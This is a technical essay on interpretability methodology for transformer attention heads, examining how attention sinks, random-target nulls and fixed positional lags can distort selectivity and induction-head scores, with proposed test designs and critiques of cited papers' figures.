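As b grows, less attention is left for the other positions, so the denominator shrinks and the ratio rises even if a stays the same. For a context of 256 tokens:

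| Attention to target | Attention to BOS | Selectivity by the printed formula | Selectivity with a measured baseline that leaves out BOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 51 | 64 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 51 | 508 |
| 0.20 | 0.79 | 51 | 5,080 |
| 0.01 | 0.985 | 2.6 | 508 |

The head in the last row gives 1% of its attention to the target, yet its ratio would still be ten times the threshold of 50. It favours the target over ordinary positions, but the ratio does not show how little attention the target receives.

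If the measured baseline includes BOS, attention on BOS no longer raises the ratio. Selectivity becomes 255a/(1 - a), which is high only when a, the share of attention on the target, is high. A previous-token head would reach 27,776 with 99.1% of its attention on the target, and an induction head would reach 681 with 73%, so those two values could arise without a sink raising them. The 98 million seems more likely to come from a baseline that excludes sinks, because otherwise all the other positions together would have to receive less than three millionths of the attention.

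Sink attention and induction can also occur in the same head. One head in Pythia 410M has a selectivity of 287 for the first token and 124 for the induction target. If both ratios have the same denominator, the induction target gets at most 30% of the head's attention. But removing this head alone halved the model's performance on the induction test. Classifying it by its highest ratio, as a first-token head, would miss its important role in induction. Xu therefore screens all heads for induction selectivity in models with many sinks, whichever class scores highest.

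A minimum on the numerator prevents the opposite mistake of counting a tiny amount of attention as strong selectivity. In one screen for heads that attend to the subject of a sentence, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* requires a ratio of at least 2 and an attention weight of at least 0.1. It also sets a small minimum on the denominator. The content contrast needs no minimum because it doesn't involve division.

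### How strict is a random-target null?

Xu also estimates how much selectivity arises by chance. For each model, the paper recomputes induction selectivity against a random position with no special role, and repeats this 500 times. It then counts the heads whose real induction selectivity lies above the 99th percentile of these values.

| Model | Heads above the null's 99th percentile |
|---|---|
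| Pythia 160M | 18.1% |
| Pythia 410M | 18.5% |
| Pythia 1B | 25.8% |
| OLMo 1B | 4.7% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 27.3% |

If the induction target were no different from a random position, about 1% of heads should pass. The share is well above that in all five models, but most of the heads that pass are probably not induction heads. In Pythia 1B, 33 of 128 heads (25.8%) pass, but only three reach the threshold of 50 for the induction circuit. A head can easily pass if it responds to repetition at all, or if its positional bias happens to favour the target.

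The counts are also uncertain. Xu recommends a selectivity of 2 as a first filter, and reports that this threshold is above the null's 99th percentile in every model and leaves 21% to 38% of heads. But in three of the five models, fewer than 19% of heads exceed the 99th percentile, so fewer than 19% should pass the higher threshold. Either one of the figures is wrong or the two counts use different versions of the measure.

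Xu gives weight to the fact that, in the two smaller Pythia models, the share of heads above the null matches an earlier estimate that 17% to 19% of heads do identifiable specialised work. The match is weak evidence for two reasons. The earlier estimate counted how many of the top 30 heads out of 144, or the top 80 out of 384, fell into any of six classes, so it could not exceed 21%. The comparison with the null also covers only induction selectivity. Xu links the differences between the 1B models to their numbers of first-token heads. OLMo 1B has the most such heads and the lowest share above the null, but Pythia 1B has the fewest and doesn't have the highest share, so the link depends largely on one model.

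### The reclassification of L3H0

A head can pass a ratio test by a wide margin without being the kind of head the test is meant to find. In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) looked for heads in GPT-2 small that detect whether a token has appeared before, without predicting what comes next. The paper compares them to a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set. The filter never misses an item that is in the set, but it sometimes reports one that isn't, and these false positives become more common as the set grows.

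Balogh wrote 100 sentences in which a word occurs twice, such as "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine", and versions that had no repeat or used a synonym. Selectivity was the mean attention from a repeated word to its first occurrence, divided by the mean attention from a unique word to a random earlier position. Four of the 144 heads stood out, including L3H0 (head 0 in layer 3, counting from 0), which gave 0.277 of its attention to the first occurrence and 0.005 to random positions, for a selectivity of 51 (95% confidence interval 42 to 61). It missed only one of 238 repeats. Balogh also required a mean attention of at least 0.05 to the first occurrence, so a small numerator was not the problem.

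L3H0 also seemed to fill up like a Bloom filter. Its rate of false positives, meaning new tokens for which its attention exceeded 0.1, rose with the number of unique tokens in the context. The Bloom filter formula fitted this curve with an R² of 0.99. However, adding unique tokens had also made the sequences longer, so Balogh repeated the experiment with every sequence fixed at 200 tokens, made up of 5 to 180 unique tokens, five new probe tokens and padding.

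| Head | False positives with 5 unique tokens | With 20 | With 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L3H0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Control heads L5H5, L7H10 and L6H9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| L1H11 | 62.7% | 97.3% | 100% |
| L0H1 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| L0H5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

L3H0's curve disappeared, and it now looked the same as heads Balogh had chosen for not being membership testers. Balogh concluded that the original curve had tracked sequence length and reclassified L3H0 as a head that attends to everything in the prefix (the earlier part of the sequence). L1H11 kept its curve, with similar fitted values in both experiments. No heads in a randomly initialised model passed the original test, but that control couldn't have caught the mistake because L3H0's behaviour was learned.

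The fixed-length experiment shows that the curve isn't evidence of a filter with limited capacity. It is less clear whether L3H0 attends broadly to the prefix, because of how Balogh defines a false positive. In a related analysis, Balogh counts a false positive when "total attention to the prefix" exceeds 0.1. The paper doesn't mention excluding position 0, the usual place for an attention sink. If the sum includes position 0, a head that puts just over 10% of its attention there produces a false positive for every new token, at every load.

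Broad attention alone would not easily give 100% at the lowest load. A head that spread its attention evenly over 200 positions would put a total of only 0.025 on five unique tokens, well below the threshold, so it could reach 100% only if the padding also counted as prefix. A sink at position 0 would give 100% whether or not the padding counted, as long as the sum included that position.

The original baseline also suggests a sink. The example sentence has ten words, so a head that attended evenly would give each position about 0.1, but L3H0 gave random earlier positions only 0.005. If the other sentences are similarly short, nearly all of its attention on unique words must have gone to positions the baseline rarely or never sampled, such as position 0 or the word itself. Attention to the word itself wouldn't count towards the prefix, so it can't explain the 100%, and position 0 is the most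 likely destination. The low baseline also accounts for much of the selectivity. L3H0's 0.277 is 51 times the original baseline, but would be less than 3 times an even-attention baseline of 0.1.

The pattern across layers fits this explanation. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu found no first-token heads in the first two layers of any model tested, but the tests did not include GPT-2 small. The three heads that passed Balogh's control are all in the first two layers, while L3H0 and the three control heads are in layers 3 to 7. For a new token, L0H1 and L0H5 must have put most of their attention on the token itself, the padding or the other probes. Balogh's experiment may therefore have separated heads mainly by where they attend when there is no match.

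L3H0 does respond to which tokens it sees. In another experiment, Balogh replaced the second occurrence of a word with words of decreasing similarity. L3H0's attention to the first word fell to background level once the similarity between the two words' embeddings dropped to 0.4 (1 means identical). This experiment measured attention to a single position instead of summing over the prefix, so a sink elsewhere couldn't affect the result in the same way. But L3H0 ranked only 50th of 144 heads in a separate test for duplicate-token heads, so it is not a clear example of that type either.

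Sequence length may not fully explain the original curve. In a second control, Balogh kept 50 unique tokens and varied the length from 55 to 200, and L3H0's false-positive rate stayed at 100%. The curve fitted to the original experiment predicts about 69% for 50 unique tokens. If the original sequences also consisted of the unique tokens plus five probes, those with 50 unique tokens were the same length as the shortest sequences in the second control. Something else must then have changed between the experiments, perhaps the way the attention was summed.

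Counting position 0 separately would resolve most of this. If L3H0's false-positive rate is still 100% without position 0, the head attends to the prefix in general. If the rate falls close to zero, the 100% came from the sink, and L3H0 may be a head that detects repeated tokens and attends to the first position when it finds none.

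## Separating content matching from a fixed positional offset

A head that always attends 49 positions back gets a perfect induction score on a repeated block of 50 tokens without comparing any tokens. Testing more random sequences with the same period doesn't make the score less misleading, because the tokens change but the induction target is still 49 positions back.

The tests by Olsson and colleagues and by Crosbie and Shutova both keep the period fixed. Tests of a model's output can have the same problem. In one experiment, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* gives each model 500 common words in random order, repeats the word at index 250, and measures the probability of every word in the list as the next token. Several models favour the word that followed the repeated word in the list. Averaging over 5,000 random orders removes the influence of word meaning, but the favoured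 word is always 249 positions back, so a preference for that distance would produce the same result.

The content contrast detects a head that attends at the same lag on every input, but not one that attends at a fixed lag only when the text repeats. Varying the repetition period detects both kinds of head.

### Short periods and ordinary heads

Very short periods confound the test even in models with no unusual heads. With a period of 2, the test sequence is BOS A B A B. The second A should attend to the first B, and the second B should attend to the second A. Both targets are the previous token, so an ideal previous-token head scores 1. With a period of 3, the target is two positions back.

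Farrell's blog post *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* describes a head that attends two positions back, in a two-layer attention-only model from the TransformerLens library. When Farrell ran the model with its positional embeddings but no token embeddings, this head gave about 0.59 of its attention to the position two back, 0.28 to the previous position and 0.10 to the position three back. Those weights would also be its approximate induction scores for periods of 3, 2 and 4, respectively. With token embeddings included, its attention spreads over roughly the last five tokens, so its scores would be less extreme.

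Using only two copies of a block in each sequence prevents blocks of different lengths from sharing a target offset. If a 24-token block appears three times, queries in the third copy have targets 23 and 47 positions back. A 48-token block that appears twice also has its targets 47 positions back, so a head that always attends 47 positions back can hit targets in both sequences.

### Varying the period and the starting position

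A better test has four parts.

1. Draw a different period for each sequence in the batch, from a range that excludes very short periods.
2. Start the first copy at a random position, and fill the remaining positions with random tokens that aren't in the block.
3. Score each sequence at its own induction targets.
4. Measure attention at the same index pairs on sequences where nothing repeats.

If sequence n has period P_n and its first copy starts at position s_n, the score over N sequences is

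$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{P_n}\sum_{i=s_n+P_n}^{s_n+2P_n-1} A_n[i,\; i-P_n+1]$$

Varying the period limits how much a purely positional head can score. Suppose that the head gives weight w(l) to the position l back, whatever the tokens are, and that the test uses K periods equally often. Its expected score is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{P} w(P-1) \le \frac{1}{K}$$

because its weights can't add up to more than 1. With 25 periods, from 24 to 48, the limit is 0.04. A head with a single fixed lag reaches it by hitting every target in one sequence out of 25. Spreading attention over all 25 lags gives the same result.

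| Ideal head | All periods 2 | All periods 36 | Periods 24 to 48, equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Previous-token head | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed-lag head at lag 35 | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Even attention over lags 23 to 47 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The limit assumes that the head can't infer the period from the query's position, so the start must vary too. If every block starts at position 1, a query at position 96 can only belong to a 48-token block, and one at position 25 can only belong to a 24-token block. The 25 periods give 900 scored queries at 72 different positions, so a rule with one guess for each position could hit 72 targets, or 8%, while the best single lag hits 48, or 5.3%.

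In tests with one query per sequence, a fixed layout can be much worse. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied sequences in which a trigger token appears twice and the model must predict the token that followed it the first time. Their training sequences have equal amounts of filler before the first trigger and between the two triggers. The amount of filler varies between sequences, but the answer is always at position (T + 1)/2, where T is the position of the second trigger. A rule that uses only position therefore gets every training sequence right, even though the lag varies, but it fails when the two stretches of filler have different lengths.

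The random start should never be position 0. In the model Farrell tested, the usual induction circuit failed when the first A was at position 0. The model gave B an average probability of 0.055 when the first A followed BOS at position 1, but only 0.0000072 when A replaced BOS. Including sequences with A at position 0 would lower a real induction head's score for reasons unrelated to the lag.

The fourth part still matters after the first three because a low limit on the score of a purely positional head doesn't show how much attention to a fixed offset contributes to a high score. Filler before the first copy provides a rough control without extra computation, since its queries can show how the head attends at the same lag when there is no match. A separate control batch is more exact because it also keeps the query positions the same.

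### A measured fixed-lag rule

In *Phase Space Attention*, an unrefereed preprint, Maitra, Sood and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that predicts each token in the second copy of a repeated block by copying the token a fixed distance back. Each sequence has 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 128, and the block is 24 to 48 tokens long, starts at a random position and is repeated once. When the distance between the copies is the same in every sequence, the rule gets 100% of the tokens right. When that distance varies, the best single choice of fixed distance gets 6.5% right.

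That is higher than 4% mainly because longer blocks contain more tokens to predict. If all tokens count equally, the best distance is 48, which covers 48 of every 900 tokens, or 5.3%. With a vocabulary of 128, accidental matches add about 0.7 percentage points, for a total of 6.1%. Choosing the best distance on a finite sample could account for the rest. Accidental matches don't affect an attention score, which depends only on the position a head attends to. The limit for a fixed-lag head is therefore 0.04 if the scorer averages within each sequence first, as in the formula for S, and 0.053 if it pools all queries.

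Maitra and colleagues also tested a rule that copies at each sequence's true period, which scored 100%. But this rule is given the period, so it doesn't have to find it by matching tokens. Token matching would sometimes be ambiguous, because with only 128 possible tokens, a block contains on average about two pairs of identical tokens at length 24 and about nine at length 48.

Maitra and colleagues warn in their preprint that a fixed-offset head can produce a high induction score even when the period varies, so they rely on other measurements to identify the circuit. The warning seems too strong for a head with a constant offset, which can't average more than 0.04 or 0.053 over the full range of periods. It applies better to low scores, since a fixed-offset head could rank first in a model whose highest score is 0.05.

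### Do trained models contain long fixed-lag heads?

The fixed-lag rule shows that the task has a shortcut, but not that any model uses it. The best evidence on trained language models comes from Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*. They looked for fixed-lag heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B by averaging each head's attention at a given lag over 500 prompts, each cut to 6,000 tokens. They left out the first four positions, which attract unusually high attention.

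All three models had heads that gave an average weight of at least 0.1 to a lag between 0 and 4. Most of these heads kept more than half of that weight on random tokens. Testing on random tokens is similar to the fourth part of the test above, since they give the head almost no useful matches.

The long-lag patterns were far weaker. For lags of 500 to 5,000, Cheng and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.001 and found heads that met it in Qwen and Llama (Gemma's context was too short). One Qwen head had a peak at lag 937. A head that spread its attention evenly over the same prompts would give that lag a weight of about 0.0004, so a weight of 0.001 is less than three times that baseline. A preference of that strength would add only about 0.002 to the induction score on two copies of a 1,000-token block.

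This leaves a gap between lags 5 and 499, which includes the lags of 24 and 49 used in the most common induction tests. Nobody appears to have reported a strong fixed-lag head in this range in a trained language model. The artefact is therefore a flaw in the test's design, but it is not known to have produced a false induction head in a large model.

There is also some reason to expect few such heads. Kawata and colleagues proved that their model learns to match tokens when the distances between triggers in its training data are diverse enough, and learns the positional shortcut when they aren't. They measure diversity with the ratio

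$$R = \frac{\max_{\ell}\; q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_{\ell} q_\ell/\ell}$$

where q_ℓ is the probability of a filler length ℓ. If all sequences have the same length, R is 1. Spreading the probability over more lengths makes it smaller, and so does shifting a range of equally likely lengths upwards. More kinds of trigger token make the requirement stricter, because the threshold for R falls in inverse proportion to their number.

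Ordinary text repeats words and phrases at many distances, which should favour matching. But the proof is weak evidence about large language models, because it covers a one-layer model that receives the previous token's identity as part of its input and is trained with a single large gradient step on each weight matrix. It applies more directly to small models trained on synthetic sequences with a fixed layout. A researcher who tests such a model with its training layout could easily mistake the positional shortcut for induction.

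Cheng and colleagues also explain how fixed-lag heads work, which suggests a check that needs no repeated text. In these heads, the queries or the keys are almost the same for every token before the model applies the rotary encoding. On average, a single direction accounts for more than 90% of the squared size of at least one of the two. The score for a pair of positions then depends almost entirely on the distance between them:

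$$\text{score}(i,j) \approx \sum_{l} a_l \cos\big(\theta_l\,(i-j) + \varphi_l\big)$$

Here θ_l are the rotary frequencies, and the amplitudes a_l and phases φ_l barely change from token to token. The head attends most at the lag where the waves line up. An induction head can't rely on this mechanism, because its queries and keys must differ between tokens for a match to stand out. A high-scoring head with nearly constant queries may therefore be attending by position rather than content, although the small varying part of its queries could still carry information about the token.

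### Induction heads that also depend on position

Real heads don't divide neatly into those that match tokens and those that follow positions. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) define the two extremes by shuffling a head's key vectors. A head acts positionally if the scores stay with the positions, and symbolically if they move with the keys. They prove that a head can do both only if it gives all earlier positions the same score.

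Many heads respond to both content and position. Urrutia and colleagues measure this by dividing a prompt into blocks, swapping two of them and checking whether the attention stays in place or moves with the text. In Gemma-2-2b-it, tested on prompts that pair 256 names with colours, the first head of layer 12 scored high on both measures. It followed content through low rotary frequencies and position through intermediate ones. A researcher applying this test to an induction head should keep each token together with its successor, because separating them would remove the pair the head detects.

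Some forms of induction require both content and positional information. If A was followed first by B and later by C, a head that should continue with the latest example has to match A and also identify the more recent match. Urrutia and colleagues prove that a simple one-head model can't do this task if it is purely positional or purely symbolic, but that a head with two rotary frequencies can. A head that prefers recent matches can therefore still be performing induction.

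Farrell's *'Recency bias' in an induction head* measures such a preference in the same two-layer model. Each test sequence has 13 tokens, with the pair A B near the start, the pair A C later, and a third A at the end, in position 12. Farrell varied the second A's position from 4 to 10, using 2,000 random sequences for each position. B and C were about equally likely to come next when the second A was at positions 4 to 7. When the second A was within four tokens of the end, C became much more likely, while the probability of B stayed about the same. The induction head also gave more attention to C as C moved closer to the end.

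The head had a similar bias on sequences of random tokens with no repeats. It tended to give more attention to later positions, and the trend continued over 48 tokens, though with more noise. Its attention to a target therefore combines the response to a match with a general preference for recent positions, so a test with a single short period would overstate how well this head finds distant matches.

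*Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* tries to separate these effects in GPT-2 models that its authors trained from scratch. They give each model 500 frequent tokens in random order, followed by an exact copy. For each head, they plot average attention against distance from the matching token, so the induction target is at +1. They select heads whose attention between -10 and +10 is highest at +1. They measure recency by fitting a straight line to the points more than 50 tokens from the match. They then subtract this line and fit an exponential decay to the points after the match to see how attention spreads to nearby tokens.

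After training on Wikitext-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, the selected heads had a clear recency slope that was absent before training. The fitted decay had a time constant of about three tokens. At the final value of 3.1 tokens, the extra attention falls by about 28% with each step beyond the target. The target then receives only 28% of the extra attention after the match, and the tokens that follow it receive the rest, which an ordinary induction score would not count.

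However, the evidence that these are induction heads is weak. Their average induction score is 0.0024, whereas an ideal head would score about 0.5. The untrained heads average 0.0007, about what uniform attention would give. The selection rule would also pick about seven of the 144 heads if their peaks fell at random among the 21 distances. It picked four before training and 20 after. On a larger web dataset, the average score reached 0.05 for 39 heads, but their curves were too irregular for the authors to isolate recency.

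The two copies are also always 500 tokens apart, so +1 on the plot always means 499 positions back from the query, and +2 always means 498. A positional preference centred near those lags would look the same as attention spreading around a match. Repeating the measurement with different distances between the copies would separate the two explanations.

### Removing or changing position information

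Deleting the positional embeddings to test whether a head depends on position gives results that are hard to interpret. When Farrell deleted them, the induction head still preferred later positions. The preference also remained when the embeddings were absent and only one of the eight first-layer heads was active, and almost any one of the eight was enough.

Farrell tentatively suggests that the cause is averaging, since the average of many unrelated vectors is shorter than the average of a few. A first-layer head that attends evenly averages two value vectors at position 2 and 50 at position 50. If the vectors are uncorrelated and equally long, the length of their average is inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so the output at position 50 is about one-fifth as long as at position 2. Later heads can then respond to the length. This explains how position could leak into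 the residual stream through the causal mask alone, but not why the effect favours later positions, because a shorter output could raise or lower the attention score depending on the weights.

A drop in the induction score after such a deletion also doesn't show that the head used a positional shortcut. Ordinary induction depends on a previous-token head, which needs positional information to identify the preceding token. In Farrell's run with token embeddings only, the previous-token head put all its attention on BOS. It could no longer supply the keys that the induction head needs, so even a genuine induction head would probably fail. Farrell's deletion test avoided this problem by measuring the recency trend on random tokens, which contained no matches.

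Training a model with weaker positional embeddings is a different intervention, because the model can adapt. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* multiplied the embeddings by 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 throughout training. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, stayed between 19.7 and 19.8, even without the embeddings. The average induction score was 0.0010 at 0, 0.0006 at 0.5, 0.0024 at 1 and 0.0055 at 2. The paper presents the increase as a sign that positional similarity helps induction heads find the next token. But the scores are all very low, and fewer heads were selected as the embeddings grew stronger, so the averages cover different groups of heads.

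Longer test sequences change the position information without removing it. Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, study a single head that uses only position. With a relative encoding such as rotary, the head can carry a fixed lag over to longer sequences, but not a lag that grows with the sequence, as in a copying task where the target is always half a sequence back. The proof covers heads whose positional score has a single highest point. In their experiments, an induction task carried over to longer sequences because the model could use the tokens themselves. If a head still finds its target after the period grows beyond the range used in earlier tests, a fixed lag can't be the reason.

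A more targeted test would change positions only at the head under study. A researcher could save the head's queries and keys, shuffle the keys, and recompute the scores, following Urrutia and colleagues' definitions. The earlier layers would be unchanged, so the previous-token head would still work.

### Plotting the score against lag and position

When a head depends on both tokens and position, a plot of its attention against lag and position is more useful than a label. The test sequences need a wide range of lags, but changing the block length to get them also changes the number of matches and the amount of repeated context. It is better to keep the block short, perhaps ten tokens, and vary the length of the random filler between the copies. The distance from a token to its copy then replaces P in the scoring formula.

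At a fixed query position, changing the lag also changes the target's absolute position. For a query at position 150, a lag of 40 puts the target at position 110, and a lag of 90 puts it at position 60. A curve of attention against lag at one query position could therefore reflect a preference for certain absolute positions. A grid with query position on one axis and lag on the other, where each cell holds the average attention to the target, separates the two effects.

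| Pattern in the grid | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| High attention in every cell | Matching that depends little on position |
| High attention that falls as the lag grows | Matching with a preference for recent tokens |
| High attention at one lag only | Fixed-lag head |
| High attention wherever the target has the same absolute position | Preference for that position |

A second grid, for the control batch, shows the head's attention weights at the same positions without a match. The difference between the grids is the content contrast for each cell. As before, the contrast depends partly on how large the weight was without a match. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.02 to a position ten tokens back and 0.002 to one 90 tokens back, and a match raises the score before the softmax by 6 in both places. The weights become about 0.89 and 0.45, so the contrast at the longer lag is about half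 as large even though the match raised both scores equally.

Plotting the change in log-odds against lag corrects for this. For a target with weight A, the log-odds are log(A/(1 - A)), and in this example they rise by 6 at both lags. Han and colleagues model a head's score as the sum of a content term and a position term. For a head that fits this model, the change would be roughly the same at every lag. A rotary encoding can make the response to a match vary with distance, which would make the curve slope or oscillate. A few queries with very high or very low weights can distort an average, so the individual values are worth plotting too.

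The same data can also produce two average attention curves, one by distance from the query and one by distance from the matching token. A fixed-lag head has a sharp peak in the first curve and a blurred one in the second, while an induction head shows the reverse. A head with a recency bias has a peak just after the match in the second curve and a slope towards recent positions in the first. The curves distinguish these explanations only if the distance between copies varies, because with a fixed distance they have the same shape.

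## Separating induction from attention sinks

A fixed-lag head can raise the induction score without matching tokens. Attention sinks usually lower it, because attention that goes to the first token can't go to the induction target. In many models most heads give the first token a large share of their attention, so even a head that matches tokens well can get a low score.

### Why attention collects on the first token

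Each row of A must sum to 1, so a head has to put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reviews more than 200 studies, describes this constraint as a widely discussed explanation for sinks. The surplus attention tends to collect on tokens that carry little information, such as BOS or a delimiter. These tokens usually have very short value vectors, so a head that attends to them adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

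Experiments that remove the constraint support this explanation. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, trained models with sigmoid attention, which weights each position separately, so a row need not sum to 1. No sinks appeared in models of up to 1 billion parameters. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, compared several attention functions in small models. Functions with positive, normalised weights produced more sinks than the same functions without normalisation. Normalisation therefore seems to matter more than the exponential in softmax.

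The constraint doesn't explain why the surplus goes to a single token, since a head could also spread it evenly. Varre and colleagues attribute the concentration to training. In their simplified model, training adjusts the attention scores and the value vectors together, and the position whose value vector starts out best aligned with the desired output receives a growing share of the attention. With a logistic loss, the attention weights converge to 1 on that position and 0 everywhere else, while with squared error the concentration is only partial. The proof lets each attention score vary freely, whereas a transformer computes its scores from queries and keys.

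Sinks may also be useful. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks stop a deep model from mixing its tokens' representations too much. They changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread to other tokens. It spread much further when they removed the BOS token.

### Measuring how common sinks are

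The usual measure comes from Gu and colleagues. For a sequence of T tokens, it averages the attention that position 0 receives from all queries:

$$\alpha_0 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1} A[i,0]$$

A head counts as a sink head if this average exceeds 0.3, and the model's sink rate is the share of its heads that pass. Gu and colleagues chose 0.3 because it is fairly strict and not very sensitive to length, but they say there is no principled way to find the best threshold. They recommend comparing models at the same length, such as 64 tokens. A head that spreads its attention evenly has an average of 0.074 with 64 tokens but 0.34 with eight, so on a short sentence a head could pass the threshold without favouring the first token.

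| Model | Sink rate on natural text | On random tokens | On one token repeated throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

On random tokens, the most relevant case for the induction test, between 70% and 91% of heads have a sink before any repetition begins. The last column is zero because those sequences contain the same token at every position. In models with rotary encoding, this gives every position the same internal representation, so no sink forms. A repeated block of different tokens doesn't have this effect, so the zeros don't mean that sinks disappear on repeated text.

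Su and colleagues cite a finding that the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. Barbero and colleagues report that in Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of the attention on a typical prompt goes to BOS, and 80% of heads form strong sinks. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the most-attended token may still receive less than 0.3 of a head's attention, and the average attention to BOS depends on the length of the text.

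The evidence on model size is mixed. Barbero and colleagues predict stronger sinks in larger models and report that the Llama 3.1 family fits the prediction. Gu and colleagues compared five model families and found that sinks grew with size only in Pythia. However, their measure has almost no room to rise in larger Llama 3 models, because the sink rate is already 99% at 8 billion parameters.

### The resting state of an induction head

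An induction head attends to the first token when it finds no match, so the same head can look like a sink on text without repeats and like an induction head on repeated text. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) describe this kind of switching in general in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*. They trained a one-layer, one-head model on character sequences in which "t", "e" and the space are triggers. The character after a trigger copies the one before the trigger, and all other characters follow ordinary letter-pair statistics. The trained head attended to the preceding character at triggers and to BOS everywhere else.

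Large models contain similar heads. Guo and colleagues found one in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B that is active on code from GitHub but dormant on Wikipedia. Barbero and colleagues examined a first-layer head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to BOS otherwise. In their example, the head's value vector was shortest for BOS and longest for the apostrophe. A researcher who measured these heads only on text that leaves them dormant would observe only their attention-sink behavior.

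On the standard repeated batch, the same head can count as both an induction head and a sink head. Suppose an ideal induction head attends to BOS throughout the first copy and to the correct target throughout every later copy. With two copies of a 50-token block, its induction score is 1. It also gives all its attention to position 0 in 51 of the 101 rows, so its average attention to that position is 0.50 and it counts as a sink head. With four copies, the average falls to 51/201, or 0.25, and the head no longer counts as a sink head.

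Varre and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring sinks only where the model can't make an informed prediction. They trained two-layer models on sequences of 13 tokens, made up of BOS, ten random tokens, a cue that corresponds to one of the ten, and the token that came after that one. In one version the cue repeats the earlier token, and in another it is a different symbol paired with that token. The sink score is a head's average attention to BOS from the ten random tokens, and a head counts as a sink head if its score is above 0.9. The score leaves out the cue, where an induction head has a match and should stop attending to BOS. They kept only models with at least 95% accuracy on the final token and looked only at the second layer, because first-layer heads typically attend to the previous token.

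Sinks emerged clearly with softmax attention, but they depended on the training loss. They formed when errors on the random tokens counted towards the loss with a weight of 0.2. When only the final token counted, almost no sinks formed with any attention function, and most heads duplicated each other. This suggests that attending to BOS keeps a head from disturbing other predictions when it has no match, rather than being part of matching, and that this matters only if training penalises errors in those predictions. Ordinary language model training does so at nearly every position.

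The results include the share of second-layer heads that are sinks, but not each head's induction score. In models with several heads per layer, some sink heads might therefore do no induction. The models with one head per layer are less ambiguous because their only second-layer head almost certainly does the induction. A sink score above 0.9 for that head would show both behaviours in one head.

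The same separation is possible in the standard test. For the queries in the second half of the sequence, a researcher can measure attention to BOS on the repeated batch and on the control batch without repetition:

$$B_{\text{rep}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=P+1}^{2P} A_{\text{rep}}[i,0], \qquad B_{\text{ctrl}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=P+1}^{2P} A_{\text{ctrl}}[i,0]$$

The control value describes the head when it is not performing induction. The first copy of the block is a poorer source for this value because early queries can attend to only a few positions. For example, the query at position 1 can attend only to BOS and itself.

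| Hypothetical head | Sink mass, control | Sink mass, repeated | Induction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head that rests on BOS | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Induction head that rests elsewhere | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Duplicate-token head that rests on BOS | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Head that stays on BOS despite a match | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

A large drop in sink mass shows that the head responds to repetition, but a duplicate-token head can produce the same drop, so we need the induction score to tell where the attention went. A head can do induction without any drop in sink mass, because it may attend to the current token or spread its attention when it has no match.

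### What excluding BOS does to the score

A strong sink can hide a strong preference for the target. Suppose a query can attend to 100 positions, and a match raises the target's pre-softmax score to 5 above that of an ordinary position. If BOS scores the same as an ordinary position, the target gets 0.60 of the attention. If BOS scores 8 above an ordinary position, the target gets only 0.046, even though its score hasn't changed.

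Excluding BOS and rescaling the remaining weights recovers this preference. For each query, the researcher divides the attention to the target by all the attention that doesn't go to BOS, then averages:

$$R = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=P+1}^{2P} \frac{A[i,\,i-P+1]}{1-A[i,0]}$$

This is exactly the score the head would get if the softmax left out BOS and all queries and keys stayed the same. In the example, it is 0.60 in both cases. But the rescaled score doesn't show how much attention the head gave to tokens other than BOS.

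| Attention to BOS | Attention to target | Score with BOS excluded | Attention outside BOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 0.0008 | 0.80 | 0.001 |

All three heads get 0.80 with BOS excluded, but they do very different amounts of work. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show that if the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is

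$$\text{output}_i \approx (1-A[i,0])\sum_{j\ne 0}\tilde{A}[i,j]\,v_j$$

where Ã holds the rescaled weights and v_j is the value vector at position j. The factor in front works like a volume control. With value vectors of similar length, the head with 0.95 on BOS writes 50 times as much as the one with 0.999 on BOS. The assumption about the sink's value vector seems reasonable for the models Fu and colleagues studied, since setting the first token's value to zero caused a negligible loss of performance.

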